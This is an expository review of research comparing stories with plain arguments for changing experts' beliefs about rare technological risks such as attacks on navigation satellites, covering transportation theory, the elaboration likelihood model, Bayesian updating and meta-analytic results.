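# Stories versus Plain Argument in Changing Expert Beliefs about Technological Risk

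## What is being compared, and for whom

Narrative persuasion is the study, by psychologists and communication researchers, of how stories change what people believe, feel and do. These researchers have often compared stories with other kinds of message, frequently on health topics and mostly with members of the public, and reviews of the results point in opposite directions, as Clark, Green and Simons (2019) note in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*. Someone who wants specialists to take an unlikely but severe technical danger seriously, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, has to decide whether to tell them a story about it or set out the reasons for worrying. Which works better depends a good deal on what one means by a story, what one compares it with, and which change in the audience one measures.

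### One risk, told twice

An attack on navigation satellites makes a convenient example. Here it is as a story:

> Ines Carver is bringing a container ship into Felixstowe in fog when her navigation screen shows the ship in a field nine miles inland. By breakfast the port has stopped work, her sister's ambulance crew is looking for addresses on a paper map, and the petrol station is taking only cash. That evening a minister says on the radio that someone has attacked the navigation satellites, and Ines fills the bath with water because she does not know what else will stop working.

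And here it is as an argument:

> Banks, railways, power companies and ambulance services get their position or time from navigation satellites. A day without the signals would cost the UK about £1.42 billion, and a week about £7.64 billion. The chance of a serious hostile attack on space systems in the next two years is between 5 and 25%, and a permanently damaged satellite can take years to replace. The country should therefore pay for a backup on the ground.

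Ines is fictional, but the services that fail around her are among those the UK Cabinet Office expects to falter within hours in its scenario *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services*. The costs come from the UK government's *Positioning navigation and timing overview*, the likelihood from *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the replacement time from the Cabinet Office's entry on *Deliberate disruption of UK space systems and space-based services*.

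The story follows a person through events in chronological order. It uses concrete details (fog, a paper map, a bath) and leaves readers to work out what anyone should do. The argument has no characters, moves from premises to a recommendation, and uses figures for a whole country. But the two texts also contain different information. Someone who read only the story would not learn how likely an attack is, and someone who read only the argument would not learn what the first morning might look like. If readers of one text end up more worried than readers of the other, either the form or the facts could be the cause. Much of the research has this problem.

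### The kinds of message

A *narrative* is a message that recounts connected events happening to characters, whether true or invented; "story" means the same thing here. Kreuter and colleagues, whose definition Clark and colleagues adopt, add that a narrative has a recognisable structure and limits in space and time. *Narratives or not?* (2025), a paper on vaccine promotion, counts anecdotes, testimonials and public service announcements as narratives. Experimenters have used narratives ranging from fifty-word posts to texts of well over a thousand words.

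An *expository argument* states claims and supports them with reasons or data, without telling a story. It can use *statistical evidence*, meaning numbers that summarise many cases, but does not need to. For example, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, which in 2026 traced seconds-long GPS outages in Europe to Russian satellites, argues without statistics that a jammer on the ground reaches only a small radius while a jammer in orbit could affect a continent. Many experimenters use a few percentages to represent argument as a whole. Finding that a story persuades better than a percentage does not show that it persuades better than a chain of reasoning, which experts more often offer one another.

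A *parable* is a short invented story told to make a general point about something else. A tale about a village that filled in its wells when the water pipe arrived could serve as a parable about dependence on satellites. A *dialogue* makes a case through two or more speakers who question and answer each other, in writing or live, so it can include both characters and arguments.

A *scenario* is a detailed account of one way the future could go, presented as possible, not certain. It may or may not be a narrative. In the Cabinet Office's account of lost navigation signals, a technical fault corrupts the data, the operators shut the service down, transport and finance break down, and full recovery takes up to several weeks. The account has a sequence of events but no character like Ines. British planners write such accounts as "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which the UK government's *National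 Risk Register 2025* (2025) defines as the worst plausible form of a risk once highly unlikely variations are excluded. Scenarios need not be written to persuade. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) offers a method for inventing them so that defenders have more in mind than a vague notion of satellite hacking.

### Three comparisons that answer different questions

The simplest experiment compares people who read a story with people who read nothing, or a text on an unrelated subject. This can show that the story had an effect, but not that it had a larger effect than an argument would, because nobody read an argument. More elaborate designs can have the same gap. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose topics include a cyberattack on satellites, compared personalised stories with unrelated writing and with a ready-made narrative, but no group read a plain argument.

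Other researchers compare a story with statistical evidence. In Clark and colleagues' materials, a man asks a work acquaintance whether to open an account at a certain bank. In one version, the acquaintance replies that 80% of its customers report being satisfied. In the other, he describes a friend whose banker carefully explained several loans and saved him thousands of dollars. Readers in a pretest judged the two pieces of advice about equally good. This design suits a communicator who has room for only one kind of evidence. But a careful reader ought to give one customer's experience and a survey of all customers different weight. If the statistic is more persuasive, that may be because it was better evidence.

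Comparing two texts that contain the same facts isolates the effect of form. In *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?*, Vandeberg, Meppelink and colleagues (2022) compared texts on childhood vaccination that ran to between 1,652 and 1,697 words. Each mentioned twelve measles symptoms and twelve vaccine side effects, in similar positions. The expository version gave the recommendations of the US Centers for Disease Control, while the narrative version described a mother weighing what was best for her child. The researchers matched the texts because critics of vaccination tend to tell personal stories and its defenders tend to publish facts and figures, so form and content usually vary together in real life. In their second experiment, with 403 participants, readers' prior hesitancy about vaccines predicted how much they resisted the text, but its format did not.

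Even this match is imperfect. A mother's deliberation is a different and weaker kind of evidence than a public health agency's recommendation, so swapping one for the other changed the content slightly as well as the form. Experimenters probably can't avoid this entirely, because a story needs characters, so "equal content" is best read as a matter of degree.

### What counts as a change of mind

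Researchers also differ in which outcomes they measure after people read the text. The table lists five, each with a question that would measure it in the satellite case.

| Outcome | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Stated probability | What is the chance, in percent, of a serious attack on navigation satellites in the next two years? |
| General belief | Do you agree that a hostile state could disable these satellites? |
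| Attitude | Should the government spend more on a ground-based backup? |
| Intention | Will you raise the subject in your own organisation this year? |
| Recall | Which services failed in the text you read? |

Stories can affect how risky people judge something to be more than they affect estimates of its probability. In an experiment reported in *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) told 277 students at the University of Erfurt about a vaccine against an invented disease and stated that either 5% or 40% of vaccinated people suffer adverse events. Each student then read twenty short posts from a simulated message board, of which either one or eight reported such an event. Among students who then estimated the probability in percent, the statistic had much more influence than the posts. The standardised coefficients, which measure the strength of each influence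 on a common scale where 0 means none, were .81 for the statistic and .15 for the posts. Other students first marked a line running from "not risky at all" to "very risky", and the posts influenced them more than the statistic did, with coefficients of .43 and .29.

So the same posts hardly changed students' percentage estimates but strongly changed their sense of risk. An experimenter would report a strong effect of stories using only the line, but a weak one using only percentages. The sense of risk was also a meaningful measure, because when the researchers entered all three risk measures together, it was the only one that predicted whether students intended to get vaccinated. The order of the questions mattered too, since among students who gave a probability before marking the line, the statistic again had more influence than the stories (.51 against .16).

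Recall is an even less direct measure of belief. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (2021) pools studies of how well people remember and understand the two kinds of text, but a reader can remember every detail of Ines's morning and still think an attack no more likely than before.

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert their results into an *effect size*. One such measure, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual answers. In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (2024), support for licensing a drug averaged 63.13 points among people who had read a plain text and 58.41 among people who had read a narrative. The difference is 4.72 points and the standard deviation is about 26, so *d* is 0.18.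 The two groups overlap almost completely, and a randomly chosen reader of the plain text would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the narrative about 55% of the time.

The other common measure, *r*, is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. For two groups of equal size, a small *r* is roughly half the corresponding *d*, so the drug result comes to an *r* of about .09. That means the choice of text accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

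Because *d* depends on spread, the same change in belief looks larger among experts if their estimates are closer together than the public's. Suppose a message raises the average estimate of a risk by half a percentage point. Among specialists whose estimates have a standard deviation of one point, *d* is 0.5. Among members of the public, with a standard deviation of twenty points, *d* is 0.025, which almost no experiment could detect.

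### Why experts may respond differently

An expert here is someone with professional training in the field at issue, though researchers draw the line in different places. Experts already know much of what a story could teach them, and they know enough to object to it. A working harbour pilot, for example, would immediately point out that Ines has radar, and might then stop trusting the story. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that participants who called themselves familiar with a topic generally changed their views less than others did. But these participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, and professional training is a much stricter standard.

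Training also makes arguments easier to follow. *Risk Versus Planning Health Narratives* (2017) notes that readers of a written argument have to spot which statements serve as reasons, fill in unstated premises, recognise the type of argument and judge it by the right criteria. Stories spare lay readers much of this work, but specialists do it routinely in their jobs, so this advantage should be smaller for them.

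Professional norms also limit what may count as a reason. British officials who assess hostile threats weigh an attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into a percentage. They use a fixed yardstick on which "remote chance" means 0 to 5% and "realistic probability" means 40 to 50%, and outside specialists challenge the results. A vivid story may make an analyst uneasy, but the analyst has to turn that unease into one of the three inputs before it can change the assessment. The Erfurt result about question order suggests that such a routine would weaken the effect of stories, but the participants were students, so the inference needs to be tested with analysts.

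Experts also have reputations to protect. When Clark and colleagues asked 235 undergraduates to rate the competence of the man who gave the banking advice, he averaged 3.65 out of 5 if he had cited statistics and 3.38 if he had told the story about his friend. The difference is modest, and the raters were students judging small talk about a bank. Still, a specialist who expects colleagues to judge the same way has some reason not to repeat even a convincing story at a meeting. The same person's answers to a private questionnaire could then differ from their public vote.

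### Why rare risks are hard to judge

Experience eventually corrects bad estimates of common dangers, but rare dangers offer few past cases to check an estimate against. Samson and Brett (2026), in *The Counterspace Surge*, report that many countries are developing ways to attack satellites but that only non-destructive means are in use in active conflicts. According to the Belfer Center, interference by Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for over a thousand commercial ships in a single day in March 2026, which is still far short of losing a whole system. In a report quoted in Trajectory Magazine's *A Vulnerable GPS*, economists estimated the cost of a thirty-day GPS outage but warned that their figures were very uncertain, partly because no such outage had ever happened.

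A record without failures can be weak evidence that a risk is low. In its 2025 risk register, the UK government put the chance of losing navigation and timing services through accident or error at 0.2 to 1% over five years. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backup systems, had called the same figure far too low in 2023, partly because it left out hostile attack, which the 2025 register rates separately. GPS has run since 1995 without a total loss of service, which is about six five-year periods. The probability of no total loss in that time would be about 99% if the true chance per period were 0.2%, and still about 53% if it were 10%. Three decades of success therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one. The official estimate for deliberate attack on space systems rose from 1 to 5% in the 2025 edition to 5 to 25% in the 2026 edition.

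Physicists met the same difficulty when they asked whether a particle collider in New York State might create a hypothetical kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calculates how much this proves. If the collider were almost certain to cause disaster, the Moon's chance of surviving this long would be around e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. If the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−1), or about 37%, on the most conservative calculation. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

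The physicists who made the original assessment at first described a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, that is an expected loss of 600,000 lives. Expertise in a field evidently does not give people a feel for tiny probabilities of enormous harm, which is one reason to think the form of a message might matter even to experts.

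Scarce feedback also limits what any experiment on such risks can prove. A researcher can measure whether a message changed people's estimates, but seldom whether it made them more accurate. The evidence can still settle the narrower question of whether a story affects an expert's beliefs differently from an argument whose content is as similar as possible.

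## How stories and arguments are thought to change beliefs

Psychologists mostly explain the effect of an argument by how carefully readers think about its claims, and the effect of a story by how absorbed they are in its events. If that is right, professional training should make people more responsive to good arguments and harder to persuade with stories. But prior knowledge can make readers more absorbed in a story, so the theories do not all lead to the same prediction about experts.

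### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used the term *transportation* for being absorbed in a story, with attention, mental imagery and feeling all focused on its events. They suggested three ways transportation could change beliefs. Absorbed readers become less aware of facts that contradict the story, so they object to it less. Imagined events come to resemble first-hand experience, which shapes attitudes strongly. Readers also grow fond of the characters, whose views and experiences then influence them more.

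The researchers measured transportation by asking readers to rate fifteen statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale. In their first experiment, 97 undergraduates read a nine-page account, based on a real case, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The account contains no explicit argument about crime, so the researchers asked about beliefs it only implied. The more absorbed half of the readers thought stabbings were more frequent than the less absorbed half did (*d* ≈ 0.43). They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

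Those results are correlations, and people who already think the world is violent might find the story more gripping. Green and Brock therefore asked another 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. These earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

In their fourth experiment, with 258 students, the researchers changed the level of absorption directly. One group read a story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who each resist the urge to kill the other. A second group read the same story while looking for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. A control group read an unrelated story or nothing at all. The word search lowered the average transportation score from 63.8 to 59.0. It also lowered agreement with beliefs that fit the story, such as that a person should lay down their life for their best friend.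 On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.86 among ordinary readers, 4.65 among those who searched for hard words and 4.50 in the control group.

The distracting task removed more than half of the story's effect. The evidence is not very strong, because the difference between the two groups of readers was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well people remembered the story. The result may still apply to experts, since a specialist who checks a scenario for technical errors reads more like the readers who were searching for words than like someone enjoying a novel.

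None of these experiments included a plain argument, and the researchers measured beliefs only in the same session that students read the story. Green and Brock thought an argument might have the larger immediate effect, because it usually states its conclusion openly, but they expected the effects of stories to last longer.

### Weighing an argument

The best-known theory of how arguments persuade is the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through in light of what one already knows. Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes two routes by which a message can change attitudes. People who are motivated and able to think hard about the message take the central route. They examine the reasons, and strong reasons persuade them much more than weak ones do. Others take the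 peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an authority.

Experts reading about their own field are able and usually motivated to think carefully about an argument, so they should take the central route. A strong argument should therefore persuade them more than it persuades the public, and a weak one less. An argument that looks strong to its author may be weak by the experts' standards, but if it survives their objections, its effect should last. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain that under this model careful thought produces attitudes that persist and resist later attempts to change them.

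Green and Brock regarded transportation, or absorption in a story, as a different process from elaboration, in which people test an argument against outside knowledge and opinions. An absorbed reader concentrates on the story and sets these aside. They also measured how much their students enjoyed thinking, a trait that predicts how closely people examine arguments. It had almost no relationship with absorption (*r* = .09) and did not predict how far students' beliefs matched the story. An analytical temperament alone may therefore offer little protection against a story, and if experts do resist stories, their knowledge is the more likely reason.

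### Getting round resistance

*Counterarguing* means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. Green and Brock found it hard to measure with stories, because students who listed their thoughts wrote things like "Horrifying" instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a claim. In their second experiment, they asked 69 students to go back over the mall story and circle every "false note", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 passages on average and the more absorbed half 4.1. Absorption may have kept readers from noticing problems, but noticing problems may also have made readers less absorbed. The second explanation is a particular worry with experts, who will notice more problems.

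Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, adapted Petty and Cacioppo's model to entertainment with a message, such as a soap opera that promotes safe sex. In their version, often called the *extended elaboration likelihood model*, absorption in the plot and responses to the characters suppress counterarguing when the implied message conflicts with the audience's beliefs. How much the audience cares about the topic should also matter less than it does with an argument. This is the most hopeful theory for using stories to reach sceptical experts, since it implies that even people with strong prior views will object less when a story absorbs them.

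*Television Dramas and Support for Controversial Public Policies* (Slater, Rouner and Long, 2006) tested these ideas on 178 students. Some watched an episode of *Law & Order* in which prosecutors in New York keep a murder case that would probably have ended in a death sentence in another state. The rest watched a drama about an elderly woman who loses her home after her female partner dies. Each group served as the control for the other. The crime drama affected support for the death penalty, but the other drama did not affect support for gay marriage.

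Among students who had watched the crime drama, political ideology no longer predicted support for the death penalty, as would be expected if the drama had suppressed ideological objections. But Slater and colleagues acknowledged that this pattern could not prove that reduced counterarguing was the cause, and only one of the two dramas had the effect. The outcome was also support for a policy, which can change without any change in factual beliefs.

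The communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé gave a broader account of resistance in 2008, which Oschatz and Marker summarise. People tend to push back when they feel pressed to change their minds. Psychologists call this response *reactance*, and it typically takes the form of thinking up counterarguments. Involvement in a story's plot can prevent this by making people less aware that anyone is trying to persuade them, and involvement with the characters can do so by creating a sense of connection and trust.

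The first of these depends on the audience not recognising the story as advocacy. A television viewer may not recognise it, but officials who plan for satellite attacks will know why a campaign group sent them a story about one.

Lower scrutiny can also hurt a communicator who has good evidence, because a reader who does not look closely enough to find the flaws in a weak case may also miss the strengths of a strong one. Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Strategic Storytelling*, therefore distinguish situations in which narratives make facts more persuasive from those in which they make facts less persuasive. Under the elaboration likelihood model, someone with strong evidence and an expert audience would usually do better to present the evidence plainly.

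### Ease of recall

Stories might also work through memory. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how probable an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut they called the *availability heuristic*. Events in a story are vivid and should be easy to recall, so readers should overestimate how likely they are. (Vivid detail can mislead in another way too, when people judge a detailed chain of events more probable than one of its own parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.)

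Vandeberg and colleagues tested this explanation in the first of their two vaccination experiments. They gave 418 British and American adults either a story or an expository text, written either for vaccination, emphasising measles symptoms, or against it, emphasising side effects. If stories work through availability, story readers should have found the emphasised harm easier to recall and judged it riskier than readers of the expository texts did. The researchers found no evidence of this. Stubborn opinions probably don't explain the result, because the researchers had excluded people with the most extreme views on vaccine safety.

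That result counts against a special effect of the narrative form, but hardly against availability, because the expository texts also listed concrete symptoms and side effects that readers could recall. The researchers also questioned people soon after they read the text. Green and Brock cite earlier research in which descriptions that evoked images had more impact after a delay than immediately.

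How much a story should influence experts through availability depends on how many examples of the risk they can already recall. An air accident investigator can recall hundreds of incidents, so one more vivid case should make little difference. But nobody can recall a total loss of satellite navigation, so an invented example could be the first thing that comes to mind, even for a specialist. Availability is therefore one reason to expect stories to influence experts' beliefs about unprecedented dangers, although no experiment described here tested that.

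### What prior knowledge does to a story

Readers who already know about a subject can be more absorbed in a story about it. In a later experiment, 152 undergraduates read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. Those who had gay friends or relatives, or who knew about fraternities, reported more transportation (absorption in the story) than the others. More absorbed readers also held beliefs closer to those the story implied, whether or not they had relevant experience.

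A harbour pilot might likewise find it easier than most people to imagine being on the bridge with Ines Carver in the fog. But in *Narrative Transportation*, a review of research since the original experiments, Green and Appel (2024) argue that personal experience probably adds to transportation only when it agrees with the story. When the two conflict, readers may become critical and stop being absorbed. An accurate story could therefore absorb experts more than it absorbs the public, but an obvious technical error could stop them from being absorbed at all. This is an extrapolation, since knowing about fraternities is far from having professional training.

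Researchers have also moved away from the idea that an absorbed reader forgets the real world. Green and Appel describe transportation as a process in which attention rises and falls. In one study they review, people who were more absorbed in a story also thought more about themselves and the real world. If the same holds for experts, they can still, to some extent, compare even a gripping story with what they know.

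The theories also disagree about what happens in the following weeks. Oschatz and Marker set out three possibilities:

- The effects of stories and arguments fade at the same rate, as new messages displace both.
- The effects of stories fade faster, because absorbed readers thought less about the issue.
- The effects of stories fade more slowly or even grow, because readers go on thinking about the characters and notice related information.

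Experts keep working on the subject after encountering a story about it, so they have more chances than the public to connect the story with real information and to discover that it was wrong.

### What the evidence implies about the speaker

A speaker's choice of evidence also affects what listeners think of the speaker. Clark and colleagues ran five experiments on this with undergraduates and online workers. In the first three, with 235, 255 and 224 participants, people read the banking advice with either the statistic or the story, then rated the adviser's warmth and competence from 1 to 5. On average, advisers who told the story scored 0.03 to 0.13 points higher on warmth but 0.11 to 0.27 points lower on competence. The gain in warmth was so small that the researchers could detect it reliably only after adjusting for the competence ratings. In the third experiment, some participants learned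 that the man asking for advice particularly wanted either facts or customers' experiences, but this made no difference.

The last two experiments used short texts arguing for "active learning", in which students solve problems together instead of listening to lectures. One text told a story and the other cited statistics. In the fourth experiment, 104 people imagined working with the writer of one of the texts. Of those paired with the storyteller, 52% preferred a friendly chat with another team to a competition against it, compared with 32% of those paired with the writer who cited statistics. In the fifth, 203 undergraduates read both texts and chose one of the writers as a partner. About 53% of those assigned to a friendly chat chose the storyteller, compared with 35% of those assigned to a competition. The students rated the storyteller about one point warmer and the other writer about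 one point more competent. These differences were much larger than when people saw only one kind of evidence.

These experiments did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about banks or teaching. Their results could still matter for persuading experts, who have to decide which of many warnings deserve their time and may judge by how competent the speaker seems. Clark and colleagues suggest that scientists, whose expertise is already clear, could use stories to seem warmer. An outsider who wants to warn specialists about a danger in their own field still has to show expertise, and opening with a story may make the outsider seem less competent. The results of the fifth experiment suggest that this effect could be greatest at a conference or hearing, where the audience can compare the storyteller with speakers who cite data.

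### How far a story should move a belief

A story may change a belief more or less than it should. *Bayes' rule* gives a standard for how much evidence ought to change a probability. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the risk is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if it is not. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain fault could bring down a national power grid, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then learns of a near miss abroad and judges that it would be three times as likely if the fault is dangerous as if it is not. Her new odds are 3 to 99, or a probability of about 2.9%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 8.3%.

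Now suppose she reads an invented story in which the fault brings down the grid. A good writer could have produced the same story whether or not the fault was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her estimate should stay at about 1%. Better writing would not change this, because a gripping story about an impossible disaster is no harder to write than one about a likely disaster. A true story can have a higher ratio, but not if someone found it by searching the records of hundreds of grids for the most alarming incident, because such a search would probably turn up something frightening even if the fault was not dangerous.

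Green and Brock's readers do not seem to have followed this rule closely. The researchers told some students that the account of the mall murder was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. A real murder is at least slight evidence of how common such murders are, yet the label made no consistent difference to students' beliefs. Many of these students could not later say which label they had seen. In the fourth experiment, students had to confirm the label before reading, and it still had no effect. But that story was about loyalty, and a true example of loyalty is not obviously better evidence than an invented one.

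Fiction can rightly change an expert's estimate by showing a mechanism that the expert had not considered. Bayes' rule in its simple form assumes that people have already considered every possibility and worked out everything that follows from what they know. Nobody has, which is why a purely logical argument can also rightly change someone's mind without reporting any new observation. Suppose the engineer reached her 1% by adding the probabilities of two separate routes to a collapse, 0.6% and 0.4%. The story describes a third, in which a loss of satellite timing disrupts equipment in several regions at once. If she checks it and her own knowledge supports a probability of 0.5%, her total should rise to about 1.5%.

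A story can also refute a claim that something is impossible. If designers say that no single fault could disable both a system and its backup, one account of a fault that does so is enough to prove them wrong, provided that every step in it is physically possible. This can matter even when the danger remains very unlikely. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, because it multiplies the existing odds, which are zero, by a likelihood ratio. If a story persuades someone to change their estimate from zero to one in ten thousand, later evidence can raise it further.

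An expert has to check the steps of a story, and being absorbed in it may make that less likely. A few plain sentences could describe the same steps and would be easier to check. A story has little legitimate advantage for an expert who would read those sentences carefully. It is more useful to an expert who would skim them, or who would accept each step without imagining how the steps could combine.

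## What the pooled experiments show

A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments by converting their results to a common scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers have published several on stories and persuasion since the 1990s. They disagree about whether stories or statistics persuade more, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the stories were compared with. Stories clearly change beliefs more than no message does, but there is no good evidence that they change beliefs more than arguments do. They may have a slightly larger effect than arguments on attitudes and intentions.

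### Stories compared with no message

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments whose control groups mostly saw no message or an unrelated one. Across 37 results from 7,376 people, the average correlation between encountering a story and holding the beliefs it implied was *r* = .17. The correlations for attitudes (.19) and intentions (.17) were similar. The correlation for behaviour was .23, but it came from only five results.

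Other researchers report *d* instead. For groups of equal size, the conversion is:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

With *r* = .17, this gives 0.34 divided by 0.985, or about 0.35. If 100 people had encountered a story and 100 had not, about 57 people in the first group and 43 in the second would give answers on the story's side of the median for all 200. If people's estimates of a risk had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the story would raise the average by about 7 points.

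Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, found a similar result for radio, television and film. They collected 377 findings from 77 experiments with 24,380 participants, with stories ranging from *The Hunger Games* to a radio programme about violence against women. In the 63 experiments where the control group got no message or an unrelated one, stories changed beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) of 0.08 to 0.55. Attitudes changed by 0.28, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21. Dramas made to persuade had almost the same average effect as dramas made to entertain (0.23 and 0.24).

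### Stories compared with statistics and arguments

In 1997 the communication researchers Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled experiments that compared stories with statistical evidence, and found statistics more persuasive. Later accounts differ on how much more. Allen, Bruflat and colleagues (2000), in *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence*, give the difference as *r* = .074 (*d* = 0.15), from 16 results and 1,836 participants. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, cite it as *r* = .101 (*d* = 0.20).

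Allen and colleagues followed this up with an experiment on 1,270 undergraduates. They used 15 messages on topics such as the validity of a college entrance test, each in four versions of about the same length. Agreement with the conclusion averaged 17.22 for the version with no evidence, 17.32 with a story, 17.58 with statistics and 17.91 with both. The standard deviation was about 5, so statistics beat stories by a *d* of only 0.05, and using both beat using neither by 0.13. The averages fell in the order the researchers had predicted, but with roughly 320 students per version, chance could easily produce the gap between any average and the next. The type of evidence also didn't affect how credible the writer seemed, whereas Clark and colleagues' participants rated people who cited statistics as somewhat more competent.

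Whether statistics or stories persuade more may depend on the outcome measured. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, analysed health messages separately by outcome and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The researchers suggest that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, whereas stories and intentions have more to do with feeling.

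Shen and colleagues pooled 25 studies of health messages, with 9,330 participants. The control groups saw messages without a story, nearly all of them factual arguments about health risks. Stories were slightly more persuasive (*r* = .063, or a *d* of about 0.13). But the studies measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so this result is not direct evidence about beliefs.

In Shen and colleagues' analysis, stories on audio or video had a significant lead (*r* = .086) and printed stories did not (*r* = .048), but the difference between the two figures was well within the range of chance. Oschatz and Marker, whose meta-analysis covers 14 studies, found the opposite pattern immediately after exposure, with a *d* of 0.23 for print and 0.08 for audio-visual stories, but that difference was not significant either. Length may matter more than medium. Among Shen and colleagues' printed stories,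 those of 400 words or more averaged an *r* of .071, compared with .007 for shorter ones.

The effects behind these averages also vary a lot. Shen and colleagues included two studies that tested both messages about the benefits of acting and messages about the harms of failing to act. In the one on breast cancer, the story did worse than the facts when the message stressed benefits (*r* = −.28) and better when it stressed harms (*r* = .19). The one on exercise had the same pattern (*r* = −.06 and .14). Warnings about disasters stress harms, so these results slightly favor using stories in them, but the breast cancer comparisons had only 58 women each.

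Oschatz and Marker included only studies that compared a story with a non-story message and measured the effects immediately and later. Immediately after exposure, stories had larger effects than non-story messages on attitudes (*d* = 0.17) and intentions (*d* = 0.16). There was almost no difference in their effects on beliefs (*d* = 0.02).

Rahmani and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in a second, smaller analysis of 14 experiments in which the non-story message had equivalent content. They found no significant difference on any outcome, and the estimate for beliefs was 0.008. The table gives all these results as *d* or its near equivalent, with positive numbers favouring the story.

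| Meta-analysis | Story compared with | Beliefs | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Mostly no message or an unrelated one | 0.35 | Attitudes 0.39, intentions 0.35, behaviour 0.47 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, main analysis | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 | Attitudes 0.28, intentions 0.30, behaviour 0.21 |
| Allen and Preiss | Statistics | Not reported separately | Overall persuasion −0.15 or −0.20 |
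| Zebregs and colleagues | Statistics | Statistics ahead | Statistics ahead on attitudes, stories on intentions |
| Shen and colleagues | Non-story health message | Not included | Overall persuasion 0.13 |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediate effects | Non-story message | 0.02 | Attitudes 0.17, intentions 0.16 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, second analysis | Non-story message with equivalent content | 0.01 | No significant difference |

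### Why the results seem to conflict

If a story and an argument each change beliefs by a third of a standard deviation, a researcher who compares the story with no message will correctly report an effect of 0.33, and one who compares it with the argument will correctly report an effect of zero. The first two rows of the table therefore don't contradict the others, and *r* = .17 doesn't show that stories are more persuasive than arguments.

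The pooled analyses still disagree about attitudes. Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had the larger effect, while Oschatz and Marker found that stories did. The messages that stories were compared with may explain part of the disagreement, because a brochure that gives reasons is a different kind of message from a percentage. The set of studies also changed over time. Shen and colleagues suggest that stories did better in their analysis than in the 1997 one partly because newer technology had allowed researchers to make better stories. All of these differences are around 0.2 or less, so adding or dropping a few studies could reverse them.

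In Rahmani and colleagues' second analysis, stories beat equivalent non-story messages by an average of 0.23 across all outcomes, but with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.60. In the main analysis, stories beat no message by 0.24. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that the non-story messages had almost no effect, which is hard to believe. More likely, the 0.23 is unreliable. It includes an estimate of 0.44 for attitudes, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.43, while the estimates for the other outcomes range only from 0.01 to 0.14.

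### What this means for beliefs

Neither estimate of the difference between stories and arguments in their effect on beliefs is precise. Rahmani and colleagues' interval runs from −0.32 to 0.34, so either format could be more persuasive than the other by as much as the full effect of a story compared with no message. Oschatz and Marker's interval is narrower, from −0.12 to 0.17, but it rests on only five studies. If people's estimates of a risk had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that interval would mean a story moves the average estimate between 2.4 points less and 3.4 points more than an argument does.

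Stories could still have a modest advantage over plain argument in changing beliefs, but a large one looks unlikely for the kinds of people and topics in these studies. Their small advantages on attitudes and intentions don't show that they change beliefs more, because a story can make people more willing to act without making them think the danger more probable. The belief results are more relevant to someone who wants a specialist to revise a probability, though intentions might matter more if the aim is to have the specialist attend a meeting about the risk.

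The pooled data also only weakly support the idea that stories persuade by absorbing people, which researchers call transportation. Seven of Oschatz and Marker's studies measured involvement in the story, and their measures overlapped enough to analyse transportation. Stories increased transportation, and people who were more transported were slightly more persuaded, but this route accounted for only about 0.01 of the stories' immediate lead of 0.14. Some of the studies used only part of the usual questionnaire, so the true share could be larger.

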